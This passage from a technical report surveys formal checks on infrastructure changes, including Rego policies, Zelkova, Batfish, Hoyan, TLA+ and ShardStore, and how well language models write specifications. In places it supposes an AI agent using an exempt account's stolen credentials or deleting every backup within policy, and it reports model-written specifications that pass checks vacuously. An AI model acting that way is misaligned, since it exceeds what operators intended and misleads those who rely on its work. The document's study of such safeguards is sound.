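Some questions are hard to express as rules. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) finds policy engines effective at structural checks, such as rejecting containers with excessive privileges, but less suited to judging whether other restorable backups make it safe to prune a directory. A rule can count the backups, but confirming that they work requires a trial restoration.

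Rules also block changes that should go ahead. A rule that allows changes only during office hours would block a repair at three in the morning. By default, a pod disruption budget can make a drain wait for an application's pods to become healthy, so a broken application can hold up maintenance on the machine it runs on. The Kubernetes documentation recommends a setting that always lets unhealthy pods be evicted.

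Operators handle false refusals by exempting certain accounts, times or sizes of change. OPA's Terraform tutorial, for instance, suggests varying the score limit by user. Sample code in InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* lets one agent account change production systems and bars another from doing so. Exemptions keep people from switching the rules off, but an agent that obtains an exempt account's credentials is exempt too.

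### Rules that are themselves wrong

InfoQ's sample code, a demonstration not meant for production, differs from the article's description. The article allows changes between 9:00 and 17:00 UTC, but the code uses New York time, which is four or five hours behind. The code blocks destructive plans but identifies them by file name, so a plan that deletes everything passes if its name doesn't end in `-destroy.plan`. It also approves each plan by its hash, a short fingerprint of the file, but the program that makes the change runs whatever configuration is in its folder. InfoQ acknowledges that nothing checks that what the program executes matches the approved hash.

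For *RegoMender*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) searched 2,847 repositories for corrections to Rego rules and kept 1,159 faulty rules whose failures they could reproduce. OPA's own checker reports most of the faults. The 196 rules that passed the checker but failed their tests are more worrying, because they would load normally and give wrong answers. Across the collection, 132 faults were linked to entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. In the paper's opening example, a rule should refuse any pod without certain labels, but if a pod has no labels field at all, the value is undefined and the rule does not refuse it. The collection can't show how often rules in daily use are wrong, since it contains only faults that somebody found and fixed.

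Zhang and colleagues also built a group of AI agents that repaired 77.9% of the rules, judged by each rule's tests. They caution that a repair can pass incomplete tests and still change what the rule's writers intended. For some restricted rule languages, a proof can cover every possible request, while tests cover only the requests someone thought to try. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, expects agents to translate compliance requirements into enforceable rules. If that happens, the reliability of AI-written rules will matter more, because AI systems would be writing the limits on other AI systems.

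### Narrowing what an agent can express

Operators can also restrict the form in which an agent proposes a change. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* argues that safe autonomy begins with defining which actions are available. It adds that successful trials in sandboxes with scripted interfaces do not justify broad autonomy in production. ARBITER strictly limits the available actions by having its planner pick one from a short fixed list.

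A looser version lets the agent choose the change but not write it. Many teams keep their Kubernetes configuration in YAML text files, and software applies whatever the files contain. Raising the number of copies of a program from three to five means changing one number in a file that may be hundreds of lines long. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) compared ways of making such edits on 83 small changes, each repeated five times, with a small model (Gemini 3.7 Flash) and a more capable one (Claude Sonnet 5).

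In Davineni's own design, the model only names the resource, the field and the new value. Fixed code then finds the exact characters to change in the file and replaces only those. If the target is missing or ambiguous, the code should reject the change. The result is a proposed one-line change that a person has to approve, because the software has no command for approving it.

| How the edit is made | Correct | Wrong, with no error | Rejected |
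|---|---|---|---|
| Small model rewrites the whole file | 2.4% | 97.6% | 0% |
| Capable model rewrites the whole file | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Capable model writes a patch, strict tool applies it | 2.7% | 0% | 97.3% |
| Capable model writes a patch, tolerant tool applies it | 82.4% | 14.0% | 3.6% |
| Fixed code changes the named field | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A patch is a short list of lines to remove and add. The capable model's patches mostly had the right content but the wrong line numbers, so the strict tool rejected them. The tolerant tool searched for a place where each patch seemed to fit, and in about one case in seven it damaged the file without reporting an error. When the capable model rewrote whole files, it got six of the 83 changes right on some attempts and wrong on others, so one successful trial is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

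The 100% in the last row follows from the experiment's design, because Davineni gave the code the correct field and value. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often a model would name the wrong ones. About 80 of the 83 changes were also in a single file. In a separate test of difficult targets, the code should have refused to edit a field that took its value from an alias (a reference to another part of the file), but it edited the wrong line.

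*CODESTRUCT* (2026) applies a similar restriction to program code. The agent selects a named function or class instead of a stretch of text, and every edit produces a syntactically valid program.

A fixed format also makes policy rules easier to write. If every request consists of a resource, a field and a new value, a rule that sets a minimum capacity only has to compare two numbers, and nobody has to work out what a rewritten file changed. But the format still allows bad choices. For example, "set the number of copies to 0" is a valid request in Davineni's format, and the code would carry it out as written. Davineni leaves it to human reviewers to decide whether a change is right.

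## What can be proved about access rules and network configurations?

Engineers use an SMT solver to check a policy against every possible request, which tests cannot do. This program takes a logical formula over data such as strings and numbers, and either finds values that make the formula true or shows that none exist. To check whether *x* + *y* is always greater than *x* − *y*, the solver searches for a counterexample and might return *x* = 5 and *y* = −1. If *y* must be positive, the solver shows that no counterexample exists, which proves the claim for infinitely many pairs of numbers.

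Large companies use such solvers every day on the policies that decide who may access data and on the configurations of routers, the devices that direct traffic through a network.

### How Zelkova checks a policy

In Amazon's cloud, an access policy is a list of statements that allow or deny requests. Each statement specifies a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and sometimes conditions, such as the network the request comes from. A policy allows a request if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does. Zelkova, an internal Amazon service, translates a policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows.

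AWS gives the example of an owner who wanted to keep one account out of a storage bucket, and who wrote a statement that allowed every principal except that account. Zelkova translated it as

(Resource = "test-bucket") ∧ (Principal ≠ 11112222333),

where ∧ means "and". Almost everyone in the world satisfies this formula, including anonymous users. A test with the unwanted account would have found nothing wrong, because the policy did keep that account out.

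Zelkova catches such mistakes by comparing the owner's policy with a reference policy that lets anonymous users in. If the owner's policy allows every request that the reference policy allows, the bucket is public. In the example, a warning appeared soon after the owner attached the policy, and an explicit "deny" statement for the one account solved the problem.

Checking whether a policy is public requires a definition of "public." *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) reports that Zelkova treats a policy as public if, among other conditions, it allows access from more than a set number of network addresses. This limit can catch mistakes such as a missing digit that turns a "/24" address range into a far larger one. The paper's counting method took less than three seconds for 99.999% of the policies evaluated.

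When a user attaches or edits a bucket policy, Amazon's storage service calls Zelkova and waits for the result, so that its Block Public Access feature can act on it. Zelkova can tell from the policy alone that a private store is being opened to strangers, before any of them has downloaded anything, whereas an error budget improves after such a change. The check works the same way whether a person or an AI agent wrote the policy.

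### Findings in place of specifications

In Zelkova's first design, a developer wrote the policy, a security engineer wrote a specification of acceptable access, and the solver compared the two and answered yes or no. Amazon's engineers found that this worked for only a limited number of uses, because writing a specification takes a lot of effort and a yes or no doesn't show whether the specification was right. They concluded that end users will not write specifications.

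They therefore reversed the roles, so the program now works out who has access and reports it as a short list of statements called findings. A person reads each finding and decides whether that access should exist.

Amazon's engineers illustrate this with a policy that has three statements. The first allows requests from either of two private networks, vpc-a and vpc-b. The second allows requests from the organisation o-2. The third denies requests from vpc-b unless they come from the organisation o-1. The policy mentions only two networks and two organisations, so every possible request falls into one of nine groups:

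| | From o-1 | From o-2 | From any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through vpc-a | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Through vpc-b | allowed | denied | denied |
| Through any other network | denied | allowed | denied |

Zelkova could query the solver about all nine groups, but the number of groups multiplies with every field a policy uses. The program instead starts with the broadest description, "any request", and makes it narrower only when necessary. "Any request" is too broad, because the policy denies a request from an unknown network and an unknown organisation. "Anything through vpc-a" is accurate and becomes a finding, with no need to consider organisations separately. "Anything through vpc-b" is too broad, so the program narrows it to requests from o-1. The result is three findings, which say that the policy allows a request if

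- it comes through vpc-a, or
- it comes from o-2, or
- it comes through vpc-b and from o-1.

These findings cover every request the policy allows, but the second also covers requests from o-2 through vpc-b, which the policy denies. A precise version would read "from o-2, except through vpc-b", but Amazon's engineers decided that such exceptions would make findings harder to judge. Overstating access is safer than understating it, but it has a minor drawback. If someone later changed the policy to allow those requests, the three findings would stay the same and the reviewer would see nothing new.

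Amazon offers this analysis to customers as IAM Access Analyzer. A customer chooses a zone of trust, either one account or a whole organisation, and the service reports access from outside it. This specification is crude, but anyone can supply it with one click. The service repeats its analysis whenever a policy changes, and at regular intervals in case it missed a change. Amazon's engineers say it took a couple of years to find the right level of simplicity.

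### When the solver runs out of time

Zelkova went from about a thousand solver queries a day to a billion within five years. Most queries take between a few hundred milliseconds and tens of seconds. Some take far longer because policies may contain wildcards, which stand for any string of characters and make the general problem very hard. Zelkova sends each query to several solvers at once and uses the first answer. In Amazon's tests, the solver process stopped after 30 seconds.

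When a query returns no answer, Zelkova treats the bucket as public. This is the cautious choice, but Block Public Access then locks the bucket, and its legitimate users lose access too. Amazon's engineers mention smart locks that rely on the same checks, so a timeout could keep people out of their homes.

A lockout can occur even when nobody has changed the policy. Amazon wanted to replace one of its solvers with a newer version, which solved some queries that the old one couldn't but timed out on others that the old one could solve. After a fix, the old version was still about twice as fast on many easy queries, so Amazon kept it and added the newer version to the set. Its engineers also found that merely reordering the parts of a formula could change the solving time, sometimes enough to cause a timeout.

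Unlike Auto GCAS's false recoveries, Zelkova's false alarms come from the difficulty of the mathematics, so operators can't remove them by adjusting a threshold. A longer time limit would help with some queries, but users would wait longer for every policy that is hard to check.

### Several policies at once

A proof about one policy may not settle who has access, because several policies can apply to the same request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role, which is an identity that a person or program can take on. The role, called Ace, belongs to account 111 and tries to read a bucket called Photo in account 222.

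Suppose Photo's policy grants access to account 111, but Ace has no policy of its own. Amazon denies Ace's request, because somebody in account 111 must also give Ace permission. Amazon also denies the request if Ace has that permission but Photo's policy grants nothing. It allows the request when both policies are in place.

If Zelkova examines Photo's policy alone, however, it finds that the policy never mentions Ace, and it concludes in the first and third cases alike that the policy doesn't grant access. No combination of these separate answers gives the right result in every case. The missing element is delegation: account 222 trusts account 111, which passes its access on to Ace. Barnett and colleagues' model therefore evaluates Photo's policy twice, once with Ace as the requester and once with account 111. It allows the request if

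*I* ∧ (*R* ∨ *D*),

where ∨ means "or", *I* means that Ace's own policy allows the request, *R* that Photo's policy allows it for Ace, and *D* that Photo's policy allows it for the account. An explicit "deny" in either policy overrides everything else.

The model is useful only if it matches the software that makes the real decisions. Barnett and colleagues generated about 1,500 test cases to cover the combinations of policy types, with each policy allowing the request, denying it explicitly or not mentioning it. The model agreed with the real software on all of them. They also wrote a program that followed Amazon's public documentation, and its answers differed from the real software's in two unusual situations. Amazon has since changed the documentation, which now warns customers about one of them.

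This evidence is strong but is not a proof. The solver proves facts about the model, while the evidence that the engine matches the model comes from tests and a line-by-line correspondence between the two.

Amazon already uses the model internally. One tool lists everyone who could reach especially sensitive customer data. Another checks whether proposed changes to organisation-wide policies would allow access that should never be possible or remove permissions that applications need. The second check matters because a policy that denies all access would pass the first but stop every application. The median query takes 182 milliseconds, and 99% take less than 349 milliseconds.

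### Cedar, a language designed for proof

Amazon's engineers worked out the mathematics of its earlier access language after building it, but they did the mathematics first for Cedar, an open-source policy language released in 2023. Cedar allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. The language has no loops, so every evaluation ends, and a program can translate policies into formulas for a solver. Cedar's developers also wrote a model of the language in Lean, a system for machine-checked mathematics, and proved basic properties of the model. They test the working program against this model on random inputs.

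Such a language can express less. Cedar cannot add up a score for a Terraform plan, as the policy in Open Policy Agent's tutorial does, so another program would have to calculate the score and pass it to the policy. This restriction is seldom a problem for access decisions, because most of them depend on a few facts about the person, the resource and the circumstances. Companies can also use Cedar to decide which tools an AI agent may call.

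### Predicting routes with Batfish

Network operators want a different guarantee, that traffic reaches its destination and doesn't go where it shouldn't. Each router has a forwarding table that lists which neighbour should receive packets for each block of addresses (a prefix). Routers fill in these tables by exchanging messages, mostly using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Operators influence the tables through configuration files, which can run to thousands of lines per router, and one wrong line can redirect traffic somewhere far away.

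Batfish, an open-source tool, predicts how a network will behave from its configuration files. It simulates the routing messages, computes the forwarding tables, and searches them for a packet that would break a given property. If it finds one, it identifies the configuration lines responsible. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (2015) describes its first use on two large university networks, where it found many violations. The operators confirmed that most were errors and fixed several within a day.

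The early version of Batfish was too slow for large companies. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that new techniques made it about a thousand times faster, and that it can now analyse networks of thousands of devices within minutes.

### A contract for each router

*Validating datacenters at scale* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2019) describes two tools that Microsoft uses to check Azure's network. SecGuru has checked rules on permitted traffic since 2013, and RCDC checks forwarding tables. Software derives a contract for each router from the data centre's design, and a solver checks each router separately against its own contract. The checks can therefore run in parallel, without a consistent snapshot of the whole network.

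Local checks can guarantee a property of the whole network. Suppose every router's contract requires it to pass a packet to all the neighbours that are one step closer to the destination. If every router meets its contract, each hop brings the packet one step closer, so a packet that starts four steps away arrives after four hops. *Switch as a Verifier* (2022) compares these contracts to loop invariants, which programmers use to prove that a repeated calculation is correct by showing that each repetition preserves some fact.

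The requirement to use *all* the closer neighbours protects redundancy. A router that uses only one of its four links still delivers every packet. Bjørner and Jayaraman (2015), in *Checking Cloud Contracts in Microsoft Azure*, point out that operators may notice a broken contract only when someone attacks the network or when correctly configured devices go offline. Checking the contracts reveals the lost redundancy before then, while an SLO doesn't register it.

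The method scales well. Tantsura (2022) describes a similar checker that continuously covers more than 100,000 devices and starts an automated or manual repair when it finds an error. But the method can check only some properties. For example, an operator might require all traffic from the internet to pass through a firewall, but a router's own table doesn't show whether a packet has already done so. *Switch as a Verifier* proposes that devices exchange a little information to check such requirements.

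### Hoyan and Alibaba's global network

Alibaba's global wide-area network, which connects its data centres, is a harder case. It has grown over many years through changes by different operators, and it lacks the symmetry of a data centre. In 2017 Alibaba started building Hoyan, which checks planned configuration changes before operators apply them. *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Ye, Yu et al., 2020) describes one planned change that would have raised the preference value of certain fixed routes from 1 to 150 on hundreds of routers. Routers choose the route with the lowest value. On two old routers, the competing routes had a value of 30, so those two routers would have stopped using the fixed routes. Hoyan found the problem before the operators made the change.

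Operators also want to know whether traffic would still arrive if some links failed. A plain simulator has to run once for each combination of failures, and with 1,000 links, there are more than 166 million ways for three to fail together. Another approach describes the entire network in one formula, but solvers can't handle formulas that large in a reasonable time. Hoyan simulates the network once and attaches a small formula to each route, recording which links must work for that route to exist. It drops any branch of the simulation that would require more than the chosen number of failures.

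In a test on 20 of Alibaba's routers with up to three failed links, Hoyan took 14 seconds. A tool that used a single formula took more than two hours, and Batfish ran out of time. Hoyan's own developers ran this comparison before Batfish's later improvements became public.

The network has since grown to more than 2,000 routers, millions of prefixes and billions of traffic flows. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *New Evolution of Hoyan* that Hoyan now spreads its work over many servers and finishes in minutes. It handles hundreds of requests a week and prevents, by their count, tens of incidents a year. Incorrect configuration used to cause 56% of Alibaba's network incidents and now causes 5%. These are the company's own figures, and a share can also fall because other kinds of incident become more common. Still, a drop this large probably reflects a real improvement.

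Size is also a problem in data centres. In *S2*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a distributed tool for networks with more than 10,000 switches, which they say earlier methods could not handle.

### Errors in the model

A check of a network's configuration is only as accurate as its model of the routers. Manufacturers interpret the same protocol differently, and their documentation often doesn't mention the differences. For example, BGP messages can carry labels that influence how other routers treat a route. Some manufacturers' routers remove these labels by default, while others pass them on. Routers from different manufacturers also differ in whether they let through traffic that matches no rule, which potentially affects 87.5% of the devices in Alibaba's network.

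Before Ye and colleagues corrected for such differences, Hoyan's predictions for half the prefixes were right at most 50% of the time. They built a tool that compares the predicted routes with the real ones and finds the first router where they differ. Six months later, the predictions for 95% of prefixes were completely accurate. They reported that Hoyan had given no false alarms and missed no errors in the previous year.

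In 2025, Yuan and colleagues gave a more cautious account. They found 16 more differences between manufacturers as Hoyan took on traffic loads and newer protocols. They also studied the causes of inaccuracy over about six months. More than half came from problems in the monitoring data Hoyan relied on, such as missing routes or an outdated map of the network, while about 6% came from differences between manufacturers. Even a perfect model would have made wrong predictions, because it would have started from the wrong state.

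The specification can also be wrong. In one case, an operator wanted to move traffic for a list of addresses from one internet provider to another. Hoyan confirmed that the listed traffic would move, but also predicted that the links to the new provider would be overloaded. The operator then added a requirement that all other routes stay the same, and Hoyan showed that some would change. The command in the change plan applied only to older internet addresses (IPv4), and the router accepted all newer ones (IPv6) by default. In another case, an operator left out this requirement. The change passed Hoyan's checks, but other routes moved unexpectedly and the operators had to roll the change back. Alibaba's software now adds the requirement by default.

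### Why proof works here

These methods suit access policies because each decision depends on little information. Amazon's engine evaluates a request using the relevant policies and a few fields, such as the principal, the action and the resource. Its evaluation rules are largely documented, whereas nobody has such a complete account of what determines a new program version's response times. Routers are an intermediate case. Their protocols have published standards, but Ye and colleagues attribute Hoyan's modelling errors mainly to manufacturers who don't disclose how their routers behave.

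The properties can also be stated in one sentence, such as "nobody outside this organisation can read this bucket" or "every server can reach every other server". Each is an invariant that a single request or packet can disprove. "The service works well" can't be disproved this way, so SLOs measure it over weeks.

Somebody still has to state the property to be proved, but the successful systems spare users most of this work. Access Analyzer derives the property from the boundary of an account, and Azure derives it from the layout of its data centres. Plotkin, Bjørner and colleagues describe large data centres as "highly regular by design" in *Scaling Network Verification using Symmetry and Surgery*. Alibaba's network is irregular, so much less can be derived from it. Ye and colleagues found it hard to know exactly what every business on the network needed, and operators who write down their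 own intentions sometimes leave things out. Most companies' infrastructure probably looks more like Alibaba's network than like an Azure data centre, because it also grew one change at a time.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof about access rules can show which requests the system will allow, but not whether it should allow them. For example, Access Analyzer might report that an outside auditor can read a company's payroll data. The finding is true whether the auditor started work yesterday or left two years ago, so someone who knows the auditor has to judge whether the access is appropriate. That person can be careless, especially when there are many findings to review.

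The same limit applies even when everyone agrees that a request should be possible. A company may want its backup administrators to be able to delete old backups, and Zelkova can prove that nobody else can delete them. If an AI agent has the administrator's role and deletes every backup, each deletion satisfies the policy and the proof remains correct.

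## Which properties of running distributed systems can be written down?

Amazon's access engine decides each request from a few policies and fields. Most cloud services do more than that, because they are distributed systems, in which many machines hold parts of the data and cooperate by exchanging messages. Messages arrive late, machines crash halfway through a task, and the same operations can give different results when they run in a different order. Engineers can still write down part of what such a system must do and have a computer check it.

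### A small specification

Suppose a store keeps one record on two servers, A and B. Clients send writes to A, which later copies them to B, and clients may read from either server. The owner wants every read to return the latest completed write. Number the writes 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let *a* and *b* be the newest write that each server holds, and *latest* the newest write that the store has confirmed to a client. The owner's wish becomes an invariant, a statement that must hold in every state the system reaches:

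*a* ≥ *latest* ∧ *b* ≥ *latest*.

TLA+, a specification language by Leslie Lamport, can express both the design and the invariant:

```
Init  == a = 0 /\ b = 0 /\ latest = 0
Write == a' = a + 1 /\ latest' = a + 1 /\ b' = b
Copy  == b' = a /\ a' = a /\ latest' = latest
Next  == Write \/ Copy
Fresh == a >= latest /\ b >= latest
```

`Init` describes the starting state, and `Next` describes the steps the system may take. The signs `/\` and `\/` mean "and" and "or", and a prime marks a variable's value after the step. In this design, server A confirms each write as soon as it has stored it.

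A model checker explores every state a design can reach. TLC, the model checker for TLA+, begins at the starting state, takes every possible step, checks the invariant in each new state, and continues until it finds no new states. Here it finds a violation after one step. After the first write, *a* and *latest* are 1 but *b* is still 0, so a client reading from B gets the old record. TLC reports the steps that led to the violation.

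The store can be repaired by confirming a write only once B holds it too. If the store finishes each write before starting the next and the model stops after three writes, this version has ten reachable states, and the invariant holds in all of them. A client can still read an unfinished write from A and then the older one from B, so an owner who wants to prevent that needs a stronger property. If B crashes permanently, the store never confirms another write, but the invariant still holds, as it would for a store that did nothing. Ruling this out requires a liveness property, such as "the store eventually confirms every write".

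### TLA+ at Amazon

Amazon's engineers have used TLA+ since 2011. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath et al., 2014) reports that it helped with ten large systems. The paper describes six specifications of 102 to 939 lines, five of which exposed bugs.

The most striking bug was in DynamoDB, a database that copies customers' data across several data centres. Its designer had already tested it extensively with simulated network faults and written informal proofs, which found several errors. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker TLC, running on ten machines, found that a particular sequence of failures and recoveries could lose data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps. Amazon had seen many combinations of events at least as complicated, so the bug was not too unlikely to matter.

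In another case, an engineer specified an algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. TLC found the bug in seconds. It then found that the fix, which the team had reviewed, did not work.

The engineers first state what has to go right, then add every event that could interfere, including network errors, crashes, failures of whole data centres and actions by human operators. A model checker tests whether the required properties hold under every combination of these events in a finite version of the system. It checks only the properties that someone has stated. It missed a liveness bug in one part of an internal lock manager because nobody had checked liveness there.

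A correct design does not guarantee correct code. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) says that engineers new to TLA+ usually ask how they can know that the code implements the verified design, and that the answer is "we do not know."

### Checking the running system

Much of Amazon's later work narrows that gap. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai) surveys this work about a decade after the 2014 report, which Brooker also co-wrote.

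Many of Amazon's programmers struggled with TLA+ because it looks like mathematics. Since 2019 the company has developed P, a language in which engineers describe a system as a set of state machines that send each other messages. The S3 team used P when it moved the storage service from eventual consistency, where a read may return old data for a while after a write, to strong consistency, where a read always returns the latest data. The move required difficult changes to the index subsystem, and checking a model of the new design helped the team remove several bugs early.

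PObserve, which Amazon built in 2023, checks the real program against such a model. It takes logs from a test or the live service and determines whether the P specification allows the recorded sequence of events. PObserve therefore finds violations only after they happen, but it finds them even if no customer has complained.

Two other techniques make rare events common enough to test. Deterministic simulation runs an entire distributed system inside a single-threaded simulator that controls timing, message order and every other source of chance. Engineers can replay an exact sequence, such as a server failing at a certain stage of a protocol. In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause errors in a test or live system. Amazon ran 733 such experiments for its retail site before its Prime Day sale in 2024. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study in which incorrect handling of nonfatal errors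 triggered 92% of the catastrophic failures examined. They add that fault injection catches many more bugs when a specification defines the right result than when engineers only look for errors in logs.

### ShardStore

*Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of checking real code. It covers ShardStore, a program that keeps pieces of customers' files on the disks of S3's servers. At the time, ShardStore had about 44,000 lines of code and held hundreds of petabytes, and its engineers were changing it constantly. Fully proving the code correct was impractical, so the team accepted weaker guarantees that the engineers could keep up to date themselves.

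Each ShardStore component has a reference model, a much simpler program with the same interface. The real index is a complex structure spread across the disk, while its model is an ordinary lookup table in memory. The models total 450 lines, about 1% of the size of the real program.

The models serve as test oracles, which define the correct results. A test generates a random sequence of operations, such as storing a value, reading one, reclaiming free space or rebooting. It runs each operation on both the model and the real system and checks that they still hold the same data. The team ran tens of millions of these sequences before every release. When a sequence failed, the tool kept shortening it as long as it still failed. It cut one sequence of 61 operations and nine crashes to six operations and one crash.

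Bornholt and colleagues divided durability into three parts, because requiring the real program and the model to hold the same data is too strict when a machine crashes or operations overlap. Without crashes or overlapping operations, the two must match exactly. After a crash, everything that ShardStore had reported as saved must still be readable. A program that never reported anything as saved would meet this condition, so ShardStore must also report everything as saved after an orderly shutdown. When operations overlap, the results must match those of running the operations one at a time in some order, a property called linearizability. The team did not check crashes during overlapping operations because it had no effective automated method for doing so.

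The checks stopped 16 issues before release: five in ordinary operation, five in crash recovery and six in overlapping operations. One of the crash bugs depended on a coincidence that few people would have thought to test for. ShardStore stored each piece of data with the same ID number at both ends, so that it could tell whether the piece was complete. A crash cut off the last few bytes of one piece's closing ID, and ShardStore then wrote a new piece in that spot. Every piece starts with a fixed two-byte marker, so if the lost bytes happened to equal the marker, the damaged piece looked complete. The routine that reclaims free space then skipped the new piece and lost it.

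Another issue could lose data if someone took a disk out of service and later returned it, which is ordinary maintenance. Two of the 16 issues were mistakes in the reference models. The tests also missed at least one bug they should have caught, which a human reviewer found in the code that runs when an item is missing from the cache. The tests rarely reached that code because they used such a large cache.

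Two specialists spent nine months on the work, and a third spent three months. By the time of the paper, engineers with no background in formal methods had been the last to edit 18% of the test code. The models and tests were about a fifth the size of the program, whereas the reported proofs for fully verified storage systems were three to ten times as long as the code.

### Controllers that reach their target

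Kubernetes controllers, the loops that compare the declared state with the actual one, need a liveness property. Anvil, a 2024 project on verified controllers, proved that a controller eventually reaches the declared state and stays there. With ◇ for "eventually" and □ for "always", and assuming that nobody changes the declaration in the meantime, this is

◇□(actual = declared).

*KUBEDIRECT* (2026), which manages pods through a chain of controllers, uses TLA+ to check a similar property, that the declared number of pods will eventually be running. The result assumes that the network connects all the controllers again and again, each time for long enough to pass a message from one end of the chain to the other.

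Controllers that are each correct on their own can still conflict. *Kivi* (2023) models several Kubernetes controllers together and checks for oscillation, which could arise if one controller kept evicting a pod that another kept putting back. It also checks that the number of pods stays at or above a minimum and that the pods are spread evenly across machines. Its models leave out details such as error handling and retries.

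### Specifications drafted by language models

Most teams lack the expertise to write specifications, and Brooker and Desai expect language models to help. Researchers have since tested how well the models write them, and found it surprisingly hard to decide when a specification is correct.

*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) gave language models English descriptions of 100 systems and checked the resulting specifications with TLC. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote valid TLA+ 87% of the time but passed the check only 16% of the time. Many specifications failed because TLC looked for properties under names that the model had not seen. With the names supplied, the pass rate rose to 26%.

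Across the three strongest models, 30 specifications passed, but some of these passes meant little. Nine described a system that never leaves its starting state, so nothing could go wrong in it. Another nine checked only that variables held the right type of data. The remaining 12 described something about the system's behavior. Only five of the 30 passed a stricter test of whether the stated property constrained the design at all, although 12 of the 30 failed simply because the test did not apply to their kind of property.

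*ALIAS*, a later paper by the same group (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), grades specifications by behaviour and ignores names. The new specification must allow only behaviour that an expert's version allows, and it must allow all of that behaviour. The second condition rules out specifications under which the system never changes state. Under the older grading by name, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 28% of 111 tasks. Newer models will probably do better.

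In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked AI systems to write a model of an existing program, which is closer to what an operator needs. They recorded runs of the real program and checked whether each one was a possible path through the AI-written model. For a spinlock, a small piece of code that lets only one thread at a time use a resource, the best AI-written models matched completely. For Etcd Raft, which keeps several copies of a database in agreement, the best attempt matched only 15% of the program's actions but satisfied 92% of the required invariants. An operator who looked only at the 92% figure would be misled, because an invariant that holds in an inaccurate model is no evidence about the real program.

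Proofs are easier to judge than specifications, because a program can check every step of a proof. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on proving properties of given TLA+ specifications. Its example is an accepted proof that a simplified version of Etcd Raft never has two leaders. Once people have agreed on a specification, they can let an untrusted AI system write the proof.

### What can be specified and what cannot

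The properties that engineers have managed to specify mostly concern data and the order of events.

| Property | Statement | Where engineers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A read returns the latest completed write | S3's index, in P |
| Durability | The system loses no saved data unless someone deletes it | DynamoDB, ShardStore |
| Crash recovery | Everything reported as saved before a crash is readable afterwards | ShardStore |
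| Isolation | Transactions that run at the same time do not interfere | Amazon's databases, from records of test runs |
| Convergence | The system reaches the declared state and stays there | Anvil, *KUBEDIRECT* |

TLA+ can express a strict limit on response time, such as a requirement that every reply arrive within 100 milliseconds. But Newcombe and colleagues point out that such a limit would be unrealistic at Amazon, because its disks, operating systems and networks give no firm guarantees about time. Amazon also accepts very short slow periods and objects only to long ones. An SLO suits that kind of requirement better than an invariant does.

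Overload is even harder to specify. When a server slows down briefly, its clients time out and resend their requests, and the extra requests slow it further, so the slowdown can outlast its cause. No component has a logic bug, and the system eventually makes progress, so it can satisfy its safety and liveness properties while customers find it unusable. In 2014, Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to model a real system so that tools could predict this behaviour.

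Brooker and Desai still describe it as an open problem. They call these metastable failures one of the main causes of unavailability in cloud systems and write that some behaviours "cannot be neatly categorized" as safety or liveness. Amazon now studies the failures with simulations, some of which reuse existing TLA+ and P models and add probabilities to estimate the distribution of response times. These estimates can help engineers choose a design, but they don't prove that the system will avoid such failures. Brooker and Desai say that the tools are at an early stage and that the modelling takes a lot of resources.

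Correct behavior when resources run out is also hard to specify. Bornholt and colleagues did not test what ShardStore does when a disk fills up, because they had no oracle for deciding whether its behavior was correct. Storage software always uses more space than the data it holds, so it is hard to test whether a disk filled up because of a space leak or normal use.

The oscillations in *Kivi* arise only when several controllers interact, so the division is not exactly between single components and whole systems. A program can detect these oscillations because they are repeating sequences of distinct states, such as a pod moving back and forth. Overload, however, depends on quantities such as load and delay, which do not fit naturally into a model made of separate steps.

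### Supervising an agent

Specifications make some of an agent's actions much less dangerous. If a storage system keeps its data through any combination of crashes and restarts, an agent can restart a server at a bad moment without losing data. The ShardStore team's fix for the bug involving returned disks made an ordinary maintenance command safer for people and programs to issue.

Like proofs about access rules, specifications don't protect against a bad command that the system executes correctly. Bornholt and colleagues write that ShardStore loses data only when its specification allows it, for example through a delete. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the real program and the reference model both delete them, so the test passes. PObserve would likewise find nothing wrong in the logs. If someone mistakenly set a service's target to 0 copies, a controller with Anvil's guarantee would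 keep it at 0 and remove any copy that an engineer started by hand.

Engineers could in principle specify the commands as well. Amazon's models already include operators' actions. If a model let an operator delete any backup at any time, TLC would find a sequence of deletions that leaves none, provided someone had thought to write an invariant requiring at least one backup to exist. The designers would then have to restrict the delete command, for instance with a minimum like the one Amazon added after the S3 outage.

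Control planes, through which agents act, have also had less of this attention than storage systems. Bornholt and colleagues had no complete reference model for some of the operations ShardStore offers to S3's control plane, and two of the 16 issues they reported were conflicts between such operations. The BugBash podcast's interview with Brooker, *Scaling Correctness*, also covers how hard it is to apply these methods to control planes.

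## Why is the same command safe in one situation and destructive in another?

A specification can define what a delete command does, but whether anyone should run it depends on facts outside the command. Suppose a cloud platform lets operators delete a storage volume, which is a virtual disk, by typing

```
delete-volume vol-7f3
```

The volume also has a descriptive label, which the command doesn't include. An infrastructure agent might send this command in any of four situations.

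- An engineer copied a database to the volume for a test last year. The test is over and no server uses the copy, so deleting it only saves money.
- The volume holds a company's customer database, which is serving requests. Deleting it halts the business.
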